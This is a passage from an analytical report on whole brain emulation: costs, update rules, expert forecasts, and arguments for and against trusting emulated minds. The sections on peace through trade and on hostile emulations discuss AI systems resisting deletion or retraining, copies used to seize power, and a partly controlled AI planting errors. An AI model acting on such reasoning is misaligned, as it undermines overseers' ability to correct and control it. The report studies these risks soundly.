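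More chips would shorten the calculation, but they would still have to exchange signals after every update. At a hundred times human speed, the whole update would have to fit into one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return. Current simulations are far slower. In 2024, one with 86 billion simplified neurons took roughly two minutes on about 14,000 chips to compute one second of brain activity.

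An hour of an emulation's work would therefore cost between 8,000 and 40,000 dollars, compared with perhaps 200 dollars for a highly paid human expert. Partly for this reason, the estimate's author doubts that emulations would be much use while advanced AI is arriving. Fifty well-chosen minds running at roughly human speed could still do something remarkable, but they couldn't replace a workforce or overwhelm a country by numbers.

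In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10^15 operations a second would probably be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain does, which is 14,000 times less than the realistic model's starting figure. At that rate, about 15 H100s could do one mind's arithmetic for 30 dollars an hour, and 1% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2027 could run about 67,000 minds instead of 50.

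But the price falls this far only if the memory requirement shrinks too. Fifteen H100s hold 1.2 terabytes, less than a thousandth of the 2 petabytes in the central estimate. Carlsmith was also asking what it takes to perform the brain's tasks, which a program quite unlike a brain might do without reproducing any particular person.

Engineers might try to reduce the computation needed by training a smaller network to imitate a full emulation, a process called distillation. The next few seconds of someone's behaviour might be fairly cheap to imitate. But to learn how that person's beliefs change over years, the smaller network might need examples from an emulation that had lived through those years, which would cost $350 million per year of running time. The smaller network might also be only a simulation, not an emulation. Until someone tries this, nobody can say whether the first generation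 of emulations would number in the dozens or the tens of thousands.

### The update rules as an engineering problem

According to the 2026 estimate, the critical unknown in the whole project is the update rules, meaning the rules by which a brain changes. Unlike chips, which can be bought, these rules have to be discovered.

Emulating a brain involves processes on different timescales. Neurons fire over milliseconds, and physiologists have had good equations for firing since the 1950s. Over seconds, a busy synapse temporarily weakens or strengthens, and fairly simple models fit the data well. Over minutes and hours, learning makes longer-lasting changes to a synapse's strength, and over days and weeks, synapses appear and disappear. The slower processes involve more of the cell's molecular machinery, and researchers understand them less well.

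One well-known learning rule strengthens a synapse if the upstream neuron fires a few tens of milliseconds before the downstream one, and weakens it if the order is reversed. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that simple versions of this rule fail to capture what happens when neurons fire in bursts or at different rates. More complicated versions do better in the laboratory, but nobody knows whether they hold for the irregular activity of the brain during everyday behavior.

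Since a detailed scan captures each synapse at only one moment, researchers need another way to find the rules for how neurons change. A laboratory could grow a large number of neurons, stimulate them in different ways, preserve each one at a chosen moment and examine its molecules. The results would form a huge table showing how a neuron of a given type, state and set of inputs changes over a given length of time.

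On a large scale, each entry might cost 30 to 100 dollars. A million entries would cost around 100 million dollars, which is small next to the cost of a scan. A hundred million entries would cost 5 to 10 billion dollars, more than the cost of all the microscopes. Nobody knows how many entries would be enough. Neurons in a dish also may not follow quite the same rules as neurons in a brain.

Simulating the molecules inside a synapse would show every intermediate step, which laboratory measurements can't, but with current methods it would cost between $20,000 and $2 million per entry. With either simulation or measurement, much of the expense would come only once, since people probably differ more in their wiring than in their update rules.

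The argument that small errors in these rules matter draws on the effects of drugs, sleep loss and brain injury. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotion, benzodiazepines interfere with forming new memories, and lack of sleep disrupts learning, all through fairly small chemical changes. By contrast, some people can still think and speak after losing large pieces of brain to injury or surgery. An emulation with slightly wrong update rules might therefore sound like the original person at first and gradually become someone else, as a person might after years on the wrong medication.

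This comparison is suggestive but not entirely fair. An injury removes one part of a brain, while a wrong rule affects every neuron that follows it. And benzodiazepines strengthen inhibitory signals that act within milliseconds, so they show that the brain is sensitive to changes in the fast processes too. The practical worry remains, because testers could detect a gross error in the fast processes through a short conversation but would learn almost nothing about the slow ones.

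### What experts expect

In 2014 Sandberg tried to forecast when a human emulation could run, in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. A Monte Carlo model picks a random value for each uncertain quantity from a range of possible values, calculates the result, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of answers. The method is still reasonable, but Sandberg chose his ranges before the fly connectomes, before AI could trace neurons well and before the boom in AI chips, so his dates are now mainly of historical interest.

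More recent forecasts come from surveys. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, report the views of 312 neuroscientists who responded between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory, and the other 279 came from the abstract lists of a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. The survey defined an emulation as a digital brain whose behaviour is indistinguishable from the original's. It asked by what year people would have emulated at least one member of each of three species, and how confident the respondents were. The median answers were:

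| Species | 10% confident by | 50% confident by | 90% confident by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The median date of 2125 is only approximate, because respondents had to choose from a list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the others responded, but they are unlikely to have done so because of an interest in emulation, since the invitation email described the survey only as one about memory.

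The same survey asked respondents to imagine an animal's brain preserved perfectly by chemical fixation followed by freezing. Their median probability that someone could in theory decode at least some long-term memories from it was 41%, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so the median does not reflect a consensus. For a full emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memory, the median was 40% if researchers had only general recordings from the same species, and 62% if they had recorded that animal's brain cells beforehand.

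The estimated chance of a full emulation was oddly close to the chance of reading a few memories, which should need much less information. Perhaps many respondents were guessing. Still, the gap between 40% and 62% matters for anyone who hopes to be emulated, because surgeons can't record every cell in a living person's brain.

People who preserve brains for a living are also fairly hopeful about emulation. They practise biostasis, the preservation of people after legal death in the hope that later technology will revive them. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues report answers from 22 of the 46 practitioners they invited between April and June 2025. On average, the practitioners put the chance that emulation would ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025 at 62%, and the chance for repair with molecular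 machines at 53%. Fourteen of the 22 expected emulation to be the first method of revival to become available.

This 62% is an average with no deadline, so it doesn't confirm the neuroscientists' 62%, which is a median answer to a different question. The practitioners also had to assume that preservation organisations would survive for as long as necessary. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose this field are likely to be optimistic about it, and several of them work for or own shares in preservation companies.

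For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including researchers on digital minds, AI specialists, philosophers and professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that one would exist by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

These dates are much earlier than the neuroscientists', but they are for digital minds in general rather than emulations. Respondents thought brain simulations were the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected the first digital mind to be an AI system built with machine learning. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important.

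### Whether other AI comes first

Most people who have considered the question expect other kinds of AI to reach human level before emulation does. In Caviola and Saad's survey, 89% of respondents thought a digital mind of any kind was unlikely to come before artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can). Caviola and Saad caution that this may partly reflect confidence that general AI is close, rather than a belief that digital minds must come later.

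The economist Robin Hanson made the best-known case for emulation arriving first in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). He argued that emulation needs better scanners, better models of cells and faster computers, all of which engineers can improve without understanding intelligence, while other AI might need a long series of unpredictable insights. Hanson had asked experienced AI researchers how far their specialities had advanced towards human ability in the previous twenty years, and a typical answer was 5 to 10% of the way. At that pace, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries.

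Those answers came before large language models, and AI has since advanced far faster than they implied. The other half of his argument has held up better, since scanners, tracing software and chips have all improved. But working out the update rules takes scientific understanding as much as engineering, and may require its own series of unpredictable insights. Few people are working on the rules, either; Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation. A successful mouse emulation would probably attract far more money, and a crash programme could still change which arrives first if progress in AI stalled or governments stopped it.

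If advanced AI comes first, emulation might follow much sooner than 2125. Experts spent 3.5 hours per neuron checking the human sample. At that rate, checking a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours, or 150 million people working for a year. AI that could do this checking reliably would remove the largest obstacle to tracing a human brain. It could also plan better experiments on the update rules and find ways to simulate them with less computation. Neuroscientists who answered 2125 may not have assumed this kind of help.

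Other steps would hardly speed up. Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature before anyone can test them. Preparing a human brain for the microscopes takes several weeks of chemistry, and a team would want to scan and emulate at least one mouse first, which adds months. The 2026 estimate puts the minimum at about six months after superhuman AI arrives, assuming around $10 billion of equipment and that everything works the first time. More than a year is more realistic. According to the estimate, extra spending before then would not make emulation or AI arrive much sooner.

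Even that schedule leaves little time to find out whether the update rules are right. To check whether an emulated person remains the same person over a year, testers must let that person live through a year, which takes more than ten weeks at five times human speed. If the person has changed by the end, the team must correct the rules and start again.

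## Arguments that an emulated mind would be a trustworthy partner

People who favour emulating humans give different reasons for trusting the result. Some think an emulation would share human values because it came from a human. Others want more copies of a few particular people, or a safer starting point for developing other AI. A legal scholar and a philosopher have argued that rights and trade could keep the peace with an artificial mind even if people don't share its values.

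### Inherited values

Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want it to pursue. Engineers who train an AI have to create that match, and they can fail in odd ways. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes an AI that learned to play a boat-racing video game. Its designers rewarded it for hitting balloons along the course, so it circled in a lagoon hitting them over and over instead of finishing the race.

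With an emulation, the hope is that nobody would have to specify what people care about, because a brain already contains it:

1. Decent people care, on the whole, about what happens to others.
2. Their concern comes from the structure of their brains and the way their brains change with experience.
3. A faithful emulation reproduces both.
4. The concern survives the move into a computer.

Therefore, an emulation of a decent person would care about what happens to others, and engineers wouldn't have to design its values.

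*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a review of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, adds that a detailed brain model might at least fail in human-like ways. People could also apply to it the intuitions and moral rules they already use with one another.

The obvious objection is that humans aren't very safe. They go to war, favour their own families and groups, and sometimes want power for its own sake. In the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon called emulations a relatively known quantity because they have human values, then admitted the downside while showing a picture of marching soldiers. Mineault and colleagues raise the same worry and would rather copy selected features of the brain, such as its capacity for cooperation, than a whole human mind with its flaws.

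Someone who still wants to emulate a whole mind can reply that a laboratory could pick a person with a long record of kindness and good judgement, whereas a newly trained AI has no such record. But the person built that record while other people could refuse them, and while they had a single body that tired and aged. Whether their decency would last without those limits depends partly on how power and isolation change people, and evidence from living people bears on that more directly than any argument about brains.

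An inaccurate copy could have bad values even if the original person had good ones. Mineault and colleagues describe a theory from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes that makes this more worrying. Byrnes divides the brain into a large part that learns from scratch, about 96% of it by his rough estimate, and a small part that steers the learning with innate drives. The small part includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, and he thinks all human motives ultimately come from it. If he is right, a team could copy the cortex perfectly and still produce someone with the original's memories and skills but different drives.

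Byrnes thinks genes largely determine the steering circuits. These circuits should therefore vary less between people than memories do, and a team could check its model of them against many other brains, which it couldn't do with a person's memories.

A small error may be more dangerous than a large one, because slightly wrong update rules might go unnoticed until someone had given the emulation an important job. At a 2019 workshop on emulation, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, raised a related worry about highly capable emulations that "aren't quite human", especially if giving up part of their humanity brought them some other advantage (Wiley, 2019, *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*).

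Even an exact copy might not stay like the original. Mineault and colleagues point to identical twins, who have the same genes and can still lead very different lives.

The inherited-values argument gives a fairly good reason to expect that an emulation would understand human concerns and be moved by them. It gives a weaker reason to trust any particular emulation, because its trustworthiness depends on who the original person was, how accurate the copy is and what its new life is like.

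### Copying trusted people

If one emulation proved trustworthy, its owner could copy it. Copies of a few chosen experts could do years of safety research in months, provided that the research is limited by good researchers' time, that an emulated researcher thinks as well as the original did, and that the copies can run fast or in large numbers.

By the estimates in the previous section, 1% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2027 could run about 50 emulations at up to five times human speed. At top speed, they would do 250 researcher-years of work in a year, or about 60 in three months. That is a serious research programme, but a government could get the same amount of work far more cheaply by hiring 250 people. Those people would also have more varied ideas than 50 copies of one expert, which would tend to have the same blind spots and try the same things first.

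Copying therefore makes sense only for someone whose judgement is very rare. Even then, the scan destroys the brain, so the laboratory would have to give up the living expert it trusted, or wait for her to die, before finding out whether the copy was any good.

Copies might also supervise other AI systems. In the most common method of aligning language models, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Emulated people could compare answers faster and for longer than living ones. But Salib and Goldstein doubt that the method will work well for much more capable AI, partly because people won't be able to evaluate what it produces. A copy of a good programmer could spend more hours looking for a hidden flaw in a million lines of code, but that wouldn't help much if the original would never have understood the flaw.

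Timing may be a bigger problem than cost. Other AI will probably reach human level first, and copied experts would then compete with systems that do most of the same work better. Wiley reports that Tallinn compared hoping to keep up with AI through emulation to helping horses keep up with cars. Mineault and colleagues see great potential in detailed brain models, which they call perhaps the "most direct path" to human-like AI, but say that the difficulties have generally made the approach less appealing over periods shorter than seven years. They also doubt that it is the most efficient route, since engineers achieved powered flight without copying birds' feathers.

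The best reply to the objection about timing is that governments might pause the development of other AI, and emulations could arrive during the pause. The pause would have to be long. Suppose emulation takes twelve months from the start of the pause, and the pause has a one-in-twelve chance of collapsing each month. The chance that it lasts long enough is (11/12)^12, or about 35%. If earlier research had shortened the work by a month, the chance would rise to about 38%. These numbers are only an illustration, but they suggest that the case for emulation as a safety measure depends much more on whether a pause happens and lasts than on getting the technology slightly sooner.

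Another difficulty is that whether a person counts as "trusted" depends on who is judging. A dictator would count a loyal officer. At the same workshop, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel raised the question of who should control AI in general. In Wiley's summary, he complained that the few people in charge are simply the corporate and military leaders who happened to take control, and that they were not selected for wisdom. The same leaders would probably choose whom to copy.

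### Emulations as a platform for building safe AI

Anna Salamon's proposal, developed with Carl Shulman, doesn't require emulations to compete with other AI for long. In the talk, she argues that a world with emulations is unstable. If human researchers can design general AI, emulated researchers can design it faster, so the world ends up with either general AI or a lasting halt to research. She lists four stable states: a controlled explosion of machine intelligence, an uncontrolled one, totalitarianism and human extinction. She asks whether going through a period of emulation first makes the good ones more likely.

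She thinks it probably does, for a combination of reasons. Rivals in an arms race have an incentive to sacrifice safety for speed. Emulations are enough like people that the leading side could prepare rules and safeguards for them before they existed. Once it had emulations, their speed could turn a small lead into a great deal of thinking time. Salamon points out that the United States was four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. Emulations running a thousand times faster than people would experience those four years as 4,000 years, which they could spend designing more careful safety measures.

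At the speeds that now look realistic for early emulations, the gain is much smaller. Four years at five times human speed is 20 years of thinking. That would still be valuable, but it's about half of one researcher's career, and few leads in AI last close to four years.

Faster thinking also wouldn't shorten every experiment. An AI system that takes three months to train still takes three months, however fast the researchers are. Salamon counts this as an advantage, because computers would seem slower to a fast emulation, so it could watch its experimental AI programs more closely. At five times human speed, a three-month training run would feel like 15 months. This would help someone supervising the run, but be very frustrating for someone who needed the result before trying the next idea. So the proposal works best if the missing piece of AI safety is mainly theory, and less well if researchers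 have to learn from many large experiments.

Emulations could also be unusually predictable workers. A laboratory could repeatedly start the same person from the same saved state, test how she behaved in different situations, and then give her a narrow role in which her behavior was known. It could also save her when she was most productive and return to that state whenever she changed. Salamon compares such a system to the panopticon, a prison design that lets guards watch every inmate, and calls it a "sort of a dystopic vision". She accepts that moral objections might rule it out, but thinks emulations would still have some advantages, such as taking a longer view because they might never die.

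The method also has a practical flaw. A researcher who is reset to the same Monday morning every week can't remember what she worked out the week before. She would have to rely on notes, and some of an experienced researcher's skill is hard to write down. If the laboratory lets her keep her memories, she learns, but she is no longer quite the person it tested. As a compromise, the laboratory could retest her every few months and save each version that passes.

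Salamon is least certain about whether anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation needs faster hardware, better brain imaging and better computational neuroscience, and progress in all three might also speed up other brain-like AI. At the 2019 workshop, Anders Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene were less worried about this. Builders need to copy what neurons do, and might manage it without discovering any general principle of intelligence that AI companies could use.

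Near the end of her talk, Salamon mentions a different order of events, in which a partly controlled AI builds the first emulations, which then help build a more advanced AI. This order is more plausible, since AI is now far ahead of emulation. But people would be relying on an AI they don't fully control to build the minds meant to make AI safe, and an error it introduced, by accident or on purpose, would be hard to find.

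### A specimen of human values

A more modest proposal is to study an emulation without giving it any important work. Its builders would have a working example of human values on a computer. They could record every neuron, pause the emulation, and rerun a decision with one thing changed. What they learned might help them align other AI. This would need only one or two emulations, running at any speed, with no access to the outside world.

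Researchers need better data on what people value. One way to find out is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's choices and infers the rewards that would explain them. Mineault and colleagues say the method works only on small problems so far, while human rewards depend on context and bodily state, and change over time. Recordings from living brains are noisy and cover few of the neurons. With an emulation, a researcher could offer the same person the same choice a thousand times, making her slightly thirstier or more frightened each time, and see which circuits changed the answer.

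But complete access doesn't guarantee understanding. Researchers have complete access to language models and can still explain only parts of how they work. They do have useful tools, and in one demonstration that Mineault and colleagues describe, adjusting a feature inside Anthropic's Claude made the model keep steering conversations back to the Golden Gate Bridge. But nobody can yet find a comparable feature for loyalty or honesty in a brain. The human brain also has at least a hundred times as many connections as the largest language models had in 2024, and many of its signals travel in loops, which makes causes harder to trace.

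For these reasons, conventional AI is probably easier to inspect at the moment. It is also much easier to test, since a company can put a language model through a million hostile conversations without great expense or the risk of distressing an emulated person. Still, some features of the brain might make an emulation easier to inspect. Neurons with similar jobs often lie close together, and Mineault and colleagues cite work suggesting that language models may pack concepts together more tightly than brains do. An emulation might therefore be easier to understand than its size suggests, especially if tools from AI research also work on emulations.

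Researchers might also learn what they need without emulation. They can interview living people, run experiments with them and read what they have written. Byrnes proposes figuring out how the innate drives behind human social and moral feelings work, making some changes to them, and building them into AI. That would require detailed knowledge of a few circuits, not a copy of anyone's memories. It would also avoid treating one person's values as representative of everyone's.

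An emulation might be uniquely able to show what a person would come to value after thinking for a very long time. No living person can spend 200 years on moral philosophy, but an emulation running at five times human speed could do so in 40. By then, the most important decisions about AI would probably be long past. The result would also be meaningful only if the emulation's update rules were accurate over two centuries, and nobody could check that against a human who had done the same.

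### Peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein study AI systems of roughly human ability whose goals differ from people's. They use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to ask how the law could give both sides a reason to leave each other alone.

Under current law, an AI system is the property of a company, which may delete or reprogram it at will, and police and courts would support the company. A system with its own goals has reason to resist, since it can't achieve them after deletion. In the model, the AI and the people can each "attack", which means trying to stop the other permanently, or "ignore" the other and pursue their own goals. For people, attacking includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. The numbers in the table are measures of how well each side does:

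| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; people 1,000 | AI 5,000; people 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0; people 5,000 | AI 3,000; people 3,000 |

If the people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. If the people ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for the people, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Both attack and get 2,000 in total, when they could have had 6,000 by leaving each other alone.

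The numbers are arbitrary except for their order, which follows from three assumptions: a successful attacker takes everything that survives, fighting destroys value, and attacking is better than being attacked.

Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects deletion. Giving it a right not to be deleted helps only sometimes. In one version of the model, an AI with this right gets 1,500 by obeying an exploitative owner, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and the owner gets 3,500. But the AI needs more than 1,000 to prefer obedience, and the owner needs more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone, so no such deal exists if there is less than 4,000 to divide. People could also withdraw the right later, and if they expected the AI to become stronger, they would be tempted to attack before it did.

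Contracts work differently because both parties gain from a trade. The two sides couldn't sign a contract not to fight, since the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it. But they could make ordinary bargains, such as trading computing time for a vaccine. Without a court, each side does best by taking what the other offers and giving nothing back. If a court makes cheaters pay damages and legal costs, both sides keep the bargain and each gains 3. After 1,667 exchanges, each has gained more than 5,000, more than it could have won by attacking.

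For this to work, the AI must be able to own property, or people could seize whatever it earned. It must also be able to sue anyone who deliberately harms it, or "work for me" would be a threat more than an offer. With these rights in place, the choices become:

| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; people 1,000 | AI 5,000; people 0 |
| **AI trades** | AI 0; people 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

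Salib and Goldstein support the model with evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review of research on trade and war found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite.

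The second table still has two stable outcomes. If the AI expects the people to attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so attacking remains its best choice. The same is true for the people. Contracts make peace possible, but each side also has to believe the other will choose it. The law can help by giving everyone a shared expectation.

Peace also requires both sides to expect trade to last. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which gives future gains less weight, and say that including it would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed before trade is the better choice. That is true only if the discount is very small. If the chance that trading ends for some other reason is more than 0.06% at each exchange, the expected gains, at 3 per exchange, never add up to 5,000. With one exchange a day, that is about a 20% chance each year. The chance would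 be much higher if an owner planned to replace the emulation with a better AI within a year.

### Whether the trade argument applies to an emulation

An emulated person could reason strategically if the copy worked, because the original could. Her goals would also conflict with her owner's, even if she were kind. Salib and Goldstein count anything an AI does for its own purposes as a cost to the company, and an emulation who wanted evenings off to talk to her family would cost it a lot in computing time.

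The model probably would not apply to the first emulations, because they would have too little power. It covers systems with some chance of escaping human control, and Salib and Goldstein put any system that people can reliably switch off in a lower category. Each early emulation would need a large data centre and have few places to escape to, so its owners could delete it without fear of retaliation. At that stage, the reasons for giving emulations rights would be fairness and better work from willing workers. The safety argument would apply only later, when emulations were cheaper and more numerous.

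An emulation might also have trouble earning enough to cover its running costs. Even a person who is worse than others at everything can gain from trade by doing what she is least bad at, and Salib and Goldstein expect this to keep trade between humans and AI worthwhile for a long time. But gaining from trade doesn't guarantee a living wage. If an emulation's hardware cost $40,000 an hour and its work was worth $200, the right to sell its labour wouldn't keep it running. It would need a sponsor, or savings from its biological life.

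In other ways, an emulation is a better candidate for peace than the AI in the model. An emulated person would already know what a promise is and how a court works, and would remember keeping and breaking agreements. The model also treats people and AI systems as two single players. Emulations of a French nurse and a Korean engineer might have more in common with their own relatives than with each other, and those relatives would probably object if a company tried to delete them. These ties would make a war between all people and all emulations less likely, although they wouldn't prevent smaller conflicts. Fifty copies of one person, however, would be closer to the single AI player in the model.

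### What a good outcome would look like

Suppose an accurate copy of the vaccine researcher from the beginning of this report wakes up in a computer. A foundation pays for her hardware, and in return she works thirty hours a week with her old laboratory. She has a simulated office and a simulated body that gets hungry and tires in the evening. Her colleagues give her the data from failed trials, and she notices that one trial resembles an experiment she ran twenty years earlier and never published. She can turn down projects, and does so when the laboratory proposes work that might make a virus more dangerous.

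When the laboratory wants a second copy of her to work on another disease, it asks her first. The new copy gets her own contract and hours. After six months the two disagree about several things, which the laboratory finds useful.

She might also advise a health ministry during an epidemic. At five times human speed, she could read a week's reports in a little over a day, then tell the minister which ones she doubted. The minister would still decide, and would have other advisers who weren't copies of her. If she were wrong, they would have a chance to say so before anyone acted on her advice.

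On Sundays she talks to her sister. Unlike a companion chatbot, she remembers the house where they grew up and can still be annoyed about an argument from 1998. Her sister may see her as the same person or as a new person with the same memories, and she may not be sure which she is. Philosophers disagree about whether being copied counts as surviving, so someone considering a scan couldn't know in advance whether it would extend her own life or leave her family a companion.

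She would have a say in changes to her mind. If the engineers found an error in her update rules, they would explain what they thought it had done to her and ask her whether to correct it. She might reasonably want to talk it over with her sister first. She could also decide to stop, and she and the foundation would have agreed beforehand on what to do with her backups.

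## Arguments that an emulated mind could become hostile or lethal

The researcher's good outcome depended on the foundation asking before it copied her and on the copy staying recognisably herself. People who fear emulations describe six ways an emulation could go wrong, and not all of them require anyone to be hostile.

### Seizing power with copies

Most coups need many people to cooperate, and any one of them can refuse or inform the police. A dictator with a loyal emulated officer could copy that officer instead of recruiting others. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines billions of copies of one emulation's saved state staffing an army, bureaucracy and police force. A fresh copy would replace each one before it had time to change its mind. He thinks such a force could uphold a liberal constitution or make a totalitarian government permanent.

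An emulation could also take power for itself. Shulman describes Nick Bostrom's warning about an emulation that makes itself more intelligent, uses that intelligence to find further improvements, and eventually imposes its values on everyone else.

Copying and speed alone give less power than this suggests. Suppose somebody runs 1,000 copies at five times human speed. In a year they do 5,000 person-years of work, about as much as an organisation with 5,000 employees. If the owner keeps them working around the clock, by replacing tired copies with rested ones, the total is higher:

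1,000 copies × 5 × 8,760 hours ÷ 2,000 hours in a normal working year ≈ 22,000 working years.

A group of 22,000 copies would be the size of a large company, but the biggest companies and armies have more than a million people each. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* treats organisations as existing examples of intelligences that routinely outperform individuals, and that people have long tried to control. Copies of one person would probably keep a secret better than 22,000 employees. The jobs the copies held would also matter a great deal. Small groups of officers have taken over countries because soldiers obeyed them.

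The copies would also be expensive to run. At 20,000 H100-equivalents each, 1,000 copies would need 20 million, a fifth of the world's AI computing at the end of 2027 by the *AI 2027* forecast. Renting that much computing would cost $350 billion a year, and a project of that size would be hard to hide. Shulman also suggests that a government might use one copy to watch each resident. For a city of a million people, that would take 20 billion H100-equivalents, or 200 times the forecast world total.

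The same actor could use those chips for conventional AI. A model that needs a terabyte of memory fits on 13 H100s, so 20 million H100s could hold about 1.5 million copies, each able to handle many requests at once. Such systems can already write software, sort through stolen documents and produce propaganda for whoever controls them. An emulation would mainly add political judgement and a character that its owner has known for years. That might greatly help a plotter who needs a few deputies he can trust, though the copied officer would know him just as well and might want to replace him.

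Hanson has long doubted that emulations would revolt. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he asks why short people don't kill all the tall people tonight, and answers that blond people might be next and that short people have tall friends. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he would let emulations live, work and trade among everyone else. His argument is reassuring about a varied population of emulations, but less so about 1,000 copies of one person, who already agree with one another and may have a single owner.

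Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. They call this prediction weaker than their others and more dependent on the scenario. Presumably, having more emulations would keep any one person's copies from dominating.

Governments could also lose control without anyone plotting against them. ORF (2026), a commentary from an Indian think tank, warns that digital minds in military or government systems could make decisions faster than people and raise the risk of escalation. An emulated adviser running at five times human speed could do five hours of thinking in each hour of a crisis. A government that fears a rival's emulated adviser might act on advice from its own before ministers have checked it.

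### A faulty emulation

An emulation could be dangerous because it's a bad copy. For example, a month of tests might miss a small mistake in one of its slower processes, such as the way hormones regulate emotion, and its owner might then put it in charge of a hospital's drug supply. Over the next year, it could grow suspicious of its colleagues or stop caring what happens to the patients, and eventually act on that suspicion or indifference.

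Hanson expects many failures to be obvious. He thinks most "proto-uploads", brain models that aren't quite good enough, would go mad or attempt suicide, and that even a good model probably would if it had no connection to the world. Zanichelli and colleagues leave open how good that connection has to be. A generic simulated body might be enough if the emulation can adapt to it, but it might need the original body's biochemistry to remain the same person.

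*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* points out that a scan is useless without the update rules. A company that had paid for a scan but didn't know all the rules would be tempted to fill the gaps with machine learning. The result might seem human at first but then learn from experience in a way no human does, which would make its faults harder for a psychiatrist to recognise.

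Debugging an emulation could be horrible. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a thought experiment in which a company builds an emulation called Emma around 2080 from the averaged brain scans of thousands of volunteers. At first she is too incoherent to have beliefs or desires. After the equivalent of several million years of biological processing, her mind resembles dreaming or psychosis. She needs about another million years of trial and error before she can think clearly. Even 1,000 copies running at five times human speed would take 200 years to get through a million years of processing. A copy of one brain, however, might need much less repair than an average of thousands.

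A disturbed emulation isn't necessarily dangerous. Someone having a psychotic episode usually struggles to organise even their own week. To do great harm, an emulation would need a fault that damages its sympathy or judgement but leaves its planning intact, and testers would have to miss that fault. Brain injuries give some idea of how often people keep the ability to plan after such damage.

Copying makes the problem worse. When one surgeon falls ill, another can take over, but 1,000 copies of a flawed state might all go wrong in the same month, including those assigned to watch the others. Hanson suggested in 1994 that uploads might also go mad or stop learning after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience. Restarting an emulation each morning from a tested state would prevent most slow faults, but the emulation would lose what it had learned since that state was saved.

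The most likely victim is the emulation itself. Gizmodo quotes a comparison of the first conscious machines to hypothetical infants whom researchers deliberately create with severe mental disabilities. The machines would suffer from their deficits and have no representative on an ethics committee.

### Value drift through self-modification

A healthy emulation might change its own values by editing its mind. Suppose an emulated vaccine researcher dulls her grief for a dead friend because it's ruining her work. A month later she strengthens her concentration, which makes her impatient with her sister. Each edit changes the person who decides on the next one, so she could approve every step and still become someone she would once have feared.

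If each edit to an emulated mind has a 1% chance of permanently damaging its concern for other people, the chance that this concern survives 100 edits is 0.99^100, or about 37%. This assumes that the risks are independent and that the emulated mind never notices and reverses the damage.

Randal Koene, who wants emulation to succeed, argues in *Embracing competitive developments* (2011) that some thinking entities will learn to modify their own reward mechanisms, which determine what feels worth pursuing, to get more reward over time. He sees evidence that humans have already started doing this. He also argues that a mind without a fixed purpose based on its drives can become nihilistic, and that competition favours minds whose rewards keep them trying to survive. Such a mind might not sacrifice much for others, even if it didn't hate them.

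Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagines uploads outsourcing their thinking to specialist programs to save money, starting with arithmetic, then language, and finally decisions about their own lives. Those who insist on doing their own thinking lose out to more efficient competitors. Eventually there may be enormous wealth but nobody conscious to enjoy it. Bostrom admits that such modules might work only with others tailored to fit them, in which case minds of roughly human design could survive. He doesn't predict that consciousness will disappear, but he sees no strong reason to be confident that it won't.

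People usually protect what they care about, which is a good reason to doubt that self-editing leads to disaster. A mother would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to her children, even if it made her happier. An emulation could keep a copy of her earlier self, wake it after each edit, and ask it whether she should continue editing.

Competition could override this caution. Shulman warns that if an alteration makes emulations more productive but risks insanity or a change of values, rivals might all have to adopt it. But the first emulations would have poor tools for editing themselves, and *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) assumes that only a limited set of tweaks will be useful. Drift through self-editing is therefore more likely once the technology is mature than among the first 50 emulations.

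### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman's main argument is that selection among copies would lead superorganisms to outcompete emulations who want to go on living. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

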